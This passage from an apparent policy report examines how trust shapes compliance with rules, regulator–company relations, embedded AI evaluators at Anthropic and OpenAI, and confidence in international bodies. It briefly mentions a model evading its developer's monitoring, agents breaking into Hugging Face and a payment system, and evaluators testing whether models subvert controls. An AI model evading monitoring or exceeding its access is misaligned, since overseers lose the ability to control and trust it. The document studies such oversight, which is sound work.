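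The link with compliance also varied by region: it was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe and close to zero elsewhere, although few studies came from outside those two regions and none came from Africa. Nearly all the studies relied on people's own reports of their behavior, and someone who wants to appear a good citizen may exaggerate both their trust and their compliance.

Comparisons between countries avoid that problem, because infections do not depend on what people tell an interviewer. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*) compared estimated infection rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as income, altitude and the season. Official ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic had no meaningful association with the adjusted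 rates, but higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. If these associations were causal, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if trust between people had been.

The larger number concerns trust between citizens, though it often appears in arguments for rebuilding trust in government. It may not isolate the effect of trust between citizens, because Bollyky and colleagues tested each social factor separately, and countries where people distrust each other also tend to have high inequality and corrupt officials. Trust in government was associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries. But when the team looked at how much people reduced their movements, it found an association with low corruption instead. This counts against the view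 that trust worked by getting people to stay at home.

Trust may also have slowed governments down early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a few days' delay could lead to many deaths. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, counted the confirmed cases that up to 31 European countries had when they closed schools and when they imposed national lockdowns. Countries where people trusted the government more, or trusted each other more, waited until they had more cases. For school closures, one standard deviation more trust between citizens was associated with 3.4 times as many cases.

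Toshkov and colleagues had expected this. A government that trusts its people to keep their distance voluntarily can start with recommendations, as Sweden did, while one that expects disobedience may impose legal restrictions immediately. Their data cannot show whether this was the reason. The high-trust countries were also richer and had more effective administrations, which may have made them overconfident, and 31 countries are too few to separate these influences. The link with trust between citizens remained after adjusting for how early the virus arrived and how free the country was.

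These results conflict less than they seem to, because Toshkov and colleagues studied how soon governments acted, while Bollyky and colleagues studied how many people eventually fell ill. Trust could have delayed strict rules and still made people more willing to follow them. Besley and Dann (2023), in *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key*, argue that European states were able to respond at all partly because people cooperated voluntarily. If so, a government can benefit from public trust on balance, but only if it does not treat that trust as a reason to wait.

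### Taxes and the price of fuel

Tax authorities have to get millions of people to do something costly. *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory that people may pay voluntarily, because they believe the authority is benevolent and works for the common good, or because they expect it to catch and punish cheats.

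In one study, 14,509 students in 44 countries imagined living in Varosia, an invented country with the same size and population as their own. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions, in which the tax authorities were either trustworthy or untrustworthy and either powerful or weak. Trustworthiness and power each increased the tax that students intended to pay and reduced intended evasion, and these effects held in very different kinds of society. Voluntary compliance was highest when the authorities were trustworthy, and compliance from fear of being caught was highest when they were powerful.

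The team found that trust and power each added less when the authority already had the other, so a government can to some extent use one in place of the other. The team had expected enforcement to work better where people trusted the authorities.

Because the students were randomly assigned, the experiment is unusually good evidence that trust affects compliance. However, they had no tax to pay, and nearly nine in ten were studying economics or business. A description of a trustworthy authority in an imaginary country is also much easier to believe than a real government's assurance that it has changed.

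Climate policy offers a closer parallel to preventing AI disasters, because people must give something up now to avoid a danger that many of them consider real but distant. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* summarises research on 23 European countries. Three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Political trust varied between countries much more than these beliefs did, and people in high-trust Sweden were more open to such taxes than people in Poland or Spain.

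Distrust may reduce support for a policy partly by raising people's estimates of its cost. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries. Those with low political trust were more likely to overestimate the costs of climate policies and were especially hostile to taxes. If this is right, burden and trust are not independent in the shortcut theory's inequality, because a distrustful citizen both doubts the benefit and overestimates the cost.

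Governments have tried to overcome resistance to pollution taxes by promising to return the revenue. Fairbrother (2017), in *When Will People Pay to Pollute?*, tested two promises about the revenue in survey experiments in Britain. Promising to spend it on environmental protection did not make people more willing to pay. Support rose sharply when people were told that cuts in other taxes would offset the new one, but political distrust appeared to undo much of the gain. A likely reason is that people who distrust politicians do not expect to receive the promised tax cut.

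The sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent. They also compare people who already differed in trust. A person who distrusts politicians may dislike fuel taxes for other reasons, such as living in a village without buses where people feel neglected by the capital.

### Whether trust is the cause

A correlation between trust in government and support for a policy can arise in at least three ways. Trust may lead people to support the policy. Support for the policy may lead people to trust the government that adopted it (reverse causality). Or a third factor, such as ideology, may affect both, as when conservatives distrust the state and also want it to spend less.

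Devine cites studies that found reverse causality, in which people's votes and judgements of public services changed their trust as well as being changed by it. For the pandemic, Devine and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that getting vaccinated or obeying the rules made people trust the government, rather than the reverse. This is reasonable, but a generally cooperative temperament could still explain both trust and compliance.

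The best way to separate these possibilities is to change people's trust and see whether their opinions also change. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, did this in three survey experiments. Randomly assigned material about political corruption produced large differences in trust between otherwise similar groups. If the shortcut theory were correct, the groups with more trust should also have been more supportive of redistributing income. The differences in support were negligible, statistically indistinguishable from zero and similar to those in two placebo experiments.

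One possible reply is that Peyton's participants did not have to give anything up, and trust should matter most when they do. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) addressed this in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in Britain. Some participants read a short article supposedly by a scientist who had worked with the government and found it either competent and honest or the opposite. A comparison group read about working in a bookshop. Everyone then said how far they trusted the government and whether it should spend more on pensions, the health service and unemployment benefits. In two of the experiments, half the participants were asked to assume that more spending would mean higher taxes when answering the spending questions.

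The articles changed trust by about a third of the usual gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They changed views on spending by at most a tenth of the party gap on that subject, too little to distinguish from no effect. Mentioning higher taxes made no significant difference.

Reading one article only weakly imitates losing trust in a government over many years, so Devine also followed about 12,600 people in a Swiss panel between 1999 and 2018. When a person's confidence in the federal government rose or fell, their views on social spending barely changed, and their views on taxing high incomes did not change at all. The results were similar after allowing for delayed effects. However, people who were generally more trusting favoured slightly more social spending, with a gap of about 0.1 on a three-point scale between the least and the most trusting.

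People who trust political institutions more do tend to be more supportive of public spending, but this correlation seems to come from lasting differences between people, not from changes in their trust. Someone's upbringing or personality might shape both their trust in institutions and their support for spending. If so, a government that raised trust would see little change in opinion on its policies, and a scandal that lowered trust would reduce support for them less than politicians fear.

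Some evidence points the other way. In Switzerland, rising trust was associated with more support for redistribution among people on the right and less among people on the left, which partly fits the idea that trust matters when a policy conflicts with people's principles. Devine also describes an earlier American experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, in which support for transfers to the poor fell slightly when trust was lowered. Participants responded to a series of critical statements about government, which may have influenced their views on spending directly as well as through trust.

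The experiments by Peyton and Devine are strong evidence about redistribution, on which most voters have long held views shaped by their party. Few people have such settled views on how governments should license or test AI models, so they may rely more on trust. Devine's meta-analysis gives this idea some support, since trust had a weaker relationship with spending than with environmental policy, where parties offer less familiar guidance. Peyton and Devine did not study compliance, for which the Varosia experiment is better evidence, and it found an effect. It is therefore less certain that falling trust erodes support for costly policies than that it makes people less willing to follow rules.

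### Which AI rules ask something of the public

All of this research concerns large populations who bear the burden of a policy themselves. Most rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) bind a handful of companies. If a law requires developers to test their models, protect them from theft and report accidents, ordinary citizens have nothing to comply with, so their trust in government cannot affect compliance. It may still affect whether legislators pass the law and keep it.

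Under the shortcut theory, even that influence should be weak as long as people don't notice the costs. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Study Shows Why People Dislike Carbon Taxes*, which describes Fairbrother's climate research, reports that regulations and energy-efficiency standards were significantly more popular than taxes. One explanation is that people see a tax as money they pay themselves, whereas the cost of a standard is hidden in the price of a product. Rules requiring AI developers to test their systems resemble efficiency standards in this respect. The research on citizens is more useful for AI measures that would make direct demands on the public.

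| Measure | What it asks of the public | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, security and accident reports at AI developers | Nothing directly | Support for efficiency standards |
| Identity checks for users of powerful models | Personal data, and no evasion | Tax compliance |
| Delayed release of new models | Waiting | Support for policies with uncertain benefits |
| Taxes or fees on AI services | Higher prices | Support for carbon taxes |
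| Instructions in an emergency | Immediate action on an official's word | Compliance and vaccination in the pandemic |

Identity checks would be meant to stop people such as would-be poisoners from getting anonymous help with chemistry, but they would also require millions of harmless users to trust that nobody will misuse a record of who they are and what they asked. Users who doubted this could borrow an account, go to a foreign provider or run a freely available model on their own computer. As with tax, the authorities could respond with enforcement, but pursuing so many individuals is expensive and intrusive, so voluntary cooperation, and therefore trust, would matter a great deal.

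If a government delayed a new model for six months of further tests, the policy would depend more on people's patience than on their obedience, because most could not get the model sooner. Any distrust would lead people to press politicians to release it. The results of Peyton and Devine suggest that a fall in trust might add little to this pressure. People who expected to gain from the model would have reason to complain whatever they thought of the government.

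If safety rules raised prices, the form of the charge would probably matter as much as its size. People might not notice a testing requirement that added a small amount to every subscription, but a separate safety levy of the same size could become unpopular. Using the levy's revenue to cut other taxes would increase support mainly among people who already trusted the government to do so.

Trust would matter most when officials issue emergency instructions. Suppose that AI agents had broken into a payment system and were spreading through home computers. Officials might ask everyone to disconnect certain devices, install an update or ignore forged messages from their bank. By analogy, the pandemic evidence suggests that whether people thought the update was safe would depend on their trust in a technical agency, while whether they followed a general order would depend on their trust in the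 government. A popular leader who dismissed the threat could lead people to refuse the update and ignore the order despite that trust. A government that trusted its citizens to act sensibly might also wait days before ordering anything, even though software can spread much faster than a biological virus.

Survey averages are of little use for judging whether frontier AI developers will comply with safety rules. A tax system can function when one person in ten cheats, but if six companies can build the most dangerous models and one ignores the rules, compliance by the other five may provide no protection. Each company's decision rests with a few directors who have lawyers, competitors and investors to think about, and a correlation of 0.11 among members of the public is almost no help in predicting what they will do.

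Enforcement is also more practical when there are few companies, since a regulator can send inspectors to six companies every month but not to every taxpayer. The Varosia results suggest that a powerful authority needs less trust, so a regulator that could impose heavy fines and stop a release might get compliance even from companies that resented it. But it would still have to recognise violations, and the companies' own staff have much of the knowledge needed to do that.

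## Trust between regulators and the firms they oversee

A regulator of frontier AI would depend on a handful of companies for most of what it knew about the technology. These companies have the training records, the internal test results and the staff who can interpret them, and they may use a new model internally long before the public sees it. AI safety may therefore depend more on whether the companies share what they find, and whether the regulator is right to believe them, than on the opinions of citizens, whom most of the rules would not bind.

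### Why a company reports bad news

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has evaded the company's monitoring. Reporting this would delay the model's release, at a cost of $10 million, and the regulator might let the details reach a competitor, at a cost of $100 million. If the company hides the problem and the regulator finds out, the fine is $200 million. Let p be the company's estimate of the chance of a leak and q its estimate of the chance of discovery. In millions of dollars, reporting costs 10 + 100p on average and hiding costs 200q.

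A company that puts p at 0.2 and q at 0.1 expects to lose $30 million by reporting the problem and $20 million by hiding it, so it hides it. If it trusted the regulator enough to put p at 0.05, its expected loss from reporting would fall to $15 million and it would report. The regulator could get the same result without more trust by raising the fine above $300 million or the chance of discovery, q, above 0.15.

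Real managers also think about their reputation and the people their product might hurt. But trust and enforcement can partly replace each other here, as they did in the Varosia tax experiment. A legislature will, however, find it easier to raise the fine than the chance of discovering a violation.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

The best-known theory of how regulators should treat the companies they oversee is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They thought that regulators who punish every violation make companies resentful and secretive, and that companies exploit regulators who only ever persuade. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and become harsher only when a company fails to respond.

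Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's possible responses as a pyramid. At the base, where most regulatory action happens, the regulator talks to the company and explains what has to change. If that fails, it sends a formal warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. At the top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. They argued that the more severe the penalty at the top, the more the regulator can achieve by talking, because both sides know what will follow if talking fails.

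The logic comes from repeated games, in which a player does well by cooperating first and then copying whatever the other side did last. It works if the two sides expect to meet many times, if the regulator can tell cooperation from evasion, and if it would use the harshest penalties, at the top of the pyramid. An AI regulator would meet the same few developers constantly, but it would struggle most to tell cooperation from evasion. Climbing the pyramid also takes time, and a regulator should not begin with a friendly conversation if the first violation could be a catastrophe. For the most dangerous models, it would make more sense to require permission in advance and keep persuasion for smaller matters.

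### Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested the value of trust in nursing home regulation in *Trust and Compliance* (1994). Government teams inspected Australian homes against 31 standards, covering matters such as medical care, privacy and residents' freedom of choice. The researchers interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 homes and compared their accounts of the inspection with the homes' compliance at the next one, about two years later. Homes tended to improve if the director felt that the inspectors had treated the staff as trustworthy.

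The same two researchers examined inspectors' style in a companion paper. Compliance rose by 39% in homes where inspectors treated staff with trust and respect while openly criticizing violations. It fell by 39% where inspectors treated staff as bad people, and fell by less where inspectors were tolerant and understanding.

The researchers did not assign inspectors to homes at random, so directors who already intended to improve may have made a better impression and received more trust. Inspectors also supplied the compliance ratings, and a good relationship might have led them to rate a home more generously. Applying the findings to AI is a larger difficulty, because an inspector at an AI company has no check on what the staff report as simple as seeing whether a nursing home resident has bedsores. Misplaced trust would therefore take longer to discover.

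### Trust alongside control

Later research mostly accepts that a regulator can trust a company and still check it. Frédérique Six and Koen Verhoest, who edited the collection *Trust in Regulatory Regimes* (2017), treat regulation as a set of relationships in which regulators, companies, politicians and citizens each decide how far to trust the others. Six has argued that inspection need not damage trust if the company accepts the purpose of the rule and sees the inspector as fair. A company that thinks the inspector is only looking for something to punish can take the same inspection as an insult.

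The European research project TiGRE (Trust in Governance and Regulation in Europe) surveyed people involved in regulating finance, food safety and data protection in nine countries. In *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (2024), Verhoest, Martino Maggetti and colleagues used the survey to distinguish good-faith trust, which comes with little suspicion, from watchful trust, in which people trust an institution but still monitor it. Watchful trust is close to what Weinberg, writing about citizens, called mistrust. People who trusted the institutions around them generally thought regulation performed better and was more legitimate. However, the same people reported their trust and rated the regulation, so generally contented respondents would give high ratings on both even in a badly regulated industry.

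### Two lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn the pilots of other airlines.

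The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, many of them about errors that no inspector could have seen.

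Trust can give a regulator information that people would otherwise keep to themselves, as it did in the FAA's reporting scheme for pilots. It is harder to say how many crashes the scheme prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The FAA gave the reports to an organisation that had no reason to betray the pilots, rather than simply asking pilots to trust the FAA itself. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement, but pilots are on board the aircraft, which gives them a motive to report that AI companies may lack. An AI company's account of an accident might also reveal to competitors how it trains its models, whereas an airline loses little by sharing a report of a confusing instruction.

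The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of a regulator trusting a company too much. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The practice is decades old, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft set off MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

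A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The FAA relied on some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, although their careers depended on the company they were supposed to check. Employees in this role knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in the role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

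### Capture and calibrated trust

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome, because companies care intensely about their own regulation and the public hardly notices it. Capture usually happens without bribery. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, or absorb its view of what is reasonable because they talk to nobody else. An AI regulator would be unusually exposed to both dangers, since few people understand frontier models and the companies can pay those people far more than a government can.

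Capture also makes high trust hard to interpret. AI developers who report complete trust in their regulator may have one that is fair and discreet, or one that has never caused them any trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed countering capture by giving a third party, such as a consumer group or trade union, access to everything the regulator sees and the power to act if the regulator does not. That would be difficult with AI, because each additional person who reads a sensitive document could leak it.

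Researchers have begun to argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the other party has proved to be. According to *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), Busuioc and Maggetti oppose treating maximum trust as a goal in itself. They argue that trust should rest on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, and take into account how vulnerable the trusting side is.

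A regulator can check a developer's safety test results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer submits 200 results and has falsified 20 of them. A regulator that repeats 20 tests chosen at random has nearly a 90% chance of picking at least one false result. If all 20 match, it has good reason to believe most of the others. If any do not, it can repeat all the tests. But random checks don't reveal dangers the company never tested for, which were part of the problem with the 737 MAX. To find those, the regulator needs people who can look around inside the company.

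### How AI companies let evaluators in

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explained why this is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour behind it arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

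In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside the company. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

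OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will spend four months with a team of six investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

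Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Details of METR's payment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
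| Who pays | METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilot lasts six weeks, and a planned follow-up in 2027 needs OpenAI's agreement |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because outsiders can't test these models in any other way. If OpenAI decided not to release a model after Transluce found a problem with it, the public would not hear about it from Transluce, though OpenAI's board would, because Transluce will give the board's safety committee an unredacted report.

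Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and it can ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards for such arrangements yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

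Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December, researchers at the AI safety group Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

### Justified trust or the company's goodwill

These arrangements have already produced findings unfavorable to the companies under review. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

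METR could also compare the public risk report with a private version. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private report was just below two, and Anthropic conceded there that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have made that correction, so it is good evidence that inside access can make a company's public statements more accurate.

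The terms have also improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Five months later, both companies had agreed to let assessors explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and OpenAI's answers. Readers can then calibrate their trust to the conditions under which an evaluator worked. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke its promise of employee-level access, but he welcomed the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

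The main objection to this arrangement is that it is voluntary. The blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff know they could lose their access if they displeased the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them. An embedded evaluator has only the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. It can persuade and publish, but if the company ignores it, nothing harsher follows unless a government steps in.

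Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as a deliberate attempt to sabotage oversight, and wrote before METR published its November findings, which are hard to reconcile with METR being captured. The point that access can be revoked is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A company that chooses its evaluators can also decline to be tested. In the same month that Anthropic promised METR access, it declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency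 concerns*.

Kydd's theory of reassurance implies that admitting an evaluator is convincing evidence of a company's good intentions only if a company with something to hide would refuse to do it. Each right to redact, approve staff or withhold documents makes admitting an evaluator safer for such a company, and therefore weaker evidence. But those rights also protect real secrets, and an honest company might not admit anyone without that protection. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where the secrets have to be protected from rival states rather than competitors.

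The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's main report from its stay at Anthropic, discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. From August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

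Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is both a respectable safety argument and a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision. The public therefore has to rely on METR's account of the evidence, which is more credible because METR was free to say that most of the evidence was missing.

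On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, under the same title (2026), that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

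## Trust in international organisations among citizens and elites

Governments can usually leave international organisations. If public distrust makes them leave, an international AI agency would need popular support in every important member state. But if they leave for their own reasons, opinion polls are a poor guide to how long the agency would last.

### How much confidence people have in international bodies

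The longest worldwide series on trust in international organisations comes from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask people how much confidence they have in the United Nations. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, a chapter of Dellmuth and Tallberg's book *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), combines the results from 1994 to 2020. The share of people with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence fell from about 58% in 1994 to 46% in 2014, then rose to 48%. The participating countries varied between rounds, which may explain part of the change.

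Trends vary by country. American confidence in the UN fell from about 55% in 1999 to 35% in 2009 and then rose to about 45%, while Japanese confidence stayed near 60%. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that opinion fluctuates without a general long-term decline. On average, people had more confidence in the UN than in their own governments, for which the figure was 41%.

Between 2017 and 2020, about 60% of people had confidence in the World Health Organization, and between 40% and 45% had confidence in the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and the International Criminal Court. Confidence was slightly lower in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and NATO. Many of these answers must reflect a vague impression, since only about 30% of people could say where the IMF has its headquarters. An AI agency would probably be even less familiar.

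Newer figures are less reassuring. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 45,658 people in spring 2026. In the median country, 55% viewed the UN favourably and 37% unfavourably. Favourable opinion had fallen in ten countries since Pew last asked, in 2024 or 2025, and had risen only in Sri Lanka. In Nigeria it dropped from 80% to 63% in a year, and in South Korea it reached its lowest level since 2007.

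These are large falls, but one or two years is too short a period to establish a trend. Pew Research Center reported a higher median of 61% in 2025, but that survey covered only 25 countries, so the two medians cannot be compared. A favourable opinion may also differ from confidence. Only 36% of Japanese people viewed the UN favourably in 2026, far below the share who expressed confidence in it a few years earlier.

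### The gap between elites and citizens

Few citizens ever deal with international organisations, but officials negotiate with them, companies lobby them and journalists report on them. Dellmuth, Tallberg and their colleagues therefore also surveyed elites, meaning people in leading positions in politics, administration, business, research, the media or civil society. Between 2017 and 2019 they interviewed 860 such people in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa, the United States and organisations that work worldwide.

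In every country except South Africa, the team could compare elites with citizens who had answered the same questions in the World Values Survey. The comparison covered 599 elites, 8,896 citizens and six organisations: the UN, the WHO, the WTO, the IMF, the World Bank and the International Criminal Court. On a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal), elites averaged 1.8 and citizens 1.4. The table shows how much the gap varied.

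| Elite average minus citizen average | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| By organisation | WTO, 0.3 | UN, 0.6 |
| By country | Philippines, −0.1 | Brazil, 0.6 |
| By type of elite | Civil society, 0.2 | Government officials, 0.6 |

Elites also had more confidence than citizens in their national governments, again by 0.4, so the gap is not limited to international bodies. The researchers chose elites to fill quotas for each profession because no complete list exists from which to draw a random sample. The figures therefore may not hold for all leaders in those countries.

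The study tested four explanations for the gap: elites might be better off and better educated, hold more liberal or left-wing values, feel more attached to the world as a whole, or trust their own country's institutions more. It paired every elite respondent with every citizen from the same country and checked whether pairs who differed more in education, for example, also differed more in confidence. It found some support for all four.

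Not all four factors explain why elites are more confident on average. Pairs in which the elite member felt closer to the world tended to show a larger gap, but elites in general felt less close to the world than citizens did, so world attachment should have narrowed the average gap. Education and confidence in the national government are more likely explanations, because elites scored higher on both. Differences in knowledge of international politics explained almost nothing.

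Confidence in government was linked to the gap between elites and citizens in every country but the United States, where such confidence depends heavily on which party is in power. People may judge international organisations by their own government, which they know better, or they may be trusting or distrustful of institutions in general. In either case, a national scandal could reduce confidence in an international AI agency that had nothing to do with it.

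About half of media and civil society leaders had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in international organisations, the lowest share of any elite group, compared with about 70% of government officials and business leaders. Among the countries surveyed, South Africa had the lowest share of confident elites, at slightly over 40%. If opinions of an AI agency followed the same pattern, the officials who negotiated its rules would have more confidence in it than the journalists and campaigners who explained those rules to the public.

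### Whose praise and criticism people believe

In *Communication by Global Elites* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg report an experiment testing whether elites can change public opinion of international organisations. Almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States took part in January 2015. Some received no message about an international organisation. Others read one sentence in which civil society organisations, their own government or the organisation itself described it as democratic or undemocratic, or as good or bad at solving problems. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Participants did this for up to four organisations.

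On average, praise raised confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. These effects are small, but they came from a single sentence, and politicians and campaigners repeat their messages for years. However, the researchers measured confidence immediately after the message, so the effects may have faded within days, and people ordinarily hear opposing messages too.

The source of the message mattered. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.36 points, and governments were about equally persuasive. International organisations did not measurably change confidence by praising themselves, but they lowered it by admitting failings. An AI agency that honestly reported its mistakes might therefore lose support, even though its honesty would be a good reason to trust it. Independent groups would be its best defenders, but their leaders are among the elites most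 sceptical of international bodies.

Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude, on weaker evidence, that criticism is more powerful than praise. Their statistical test shows that people who read praise ended up more confident than people who read criticism, which would be true even if both messages had equally strong effects. The two effects differ by only 0.04 points, and praise had the larger effect for governments and civil society organisations.

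Criticism from a government lowered confidence only among people who identified with a party in that government. In a separate experiment, summarised in the book's *Conclusion* (2023), messages from political parties about NATO and the UN had effects mainly in the United States, and there mainly among Democrats. German parties, which disagree less about foreign policy, had little influence on their supporters.

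People were also harder to persuade about organisations they had already heard debated. Praise increased confidence in the UN, the IMF and the WTO but not in the European Union (EU) or the North American Free Trade Agreement. Public opinion about a new AI agency would be largely unformed, so the first prominent people to describe it might have unusual influence.

### Fair procedure and good results

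An agency could seek support by making decisions fairly or by solving the problem it was set up to address. In the 2015 experiment, messages about democratic procedure and messages about performance had almost identical effects. In 2019 Dellmuth and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to compare several qualities of organisations at once. About 2,000 people per country in Germany and the United States saw four pairs of imaginary organisations and rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9.

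| Change in the imaginary organisation | Effect in the United States | Effect in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| From limited to extensive power over member states | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| From confidential to public information about decisions | +0.46 | +0.46 |
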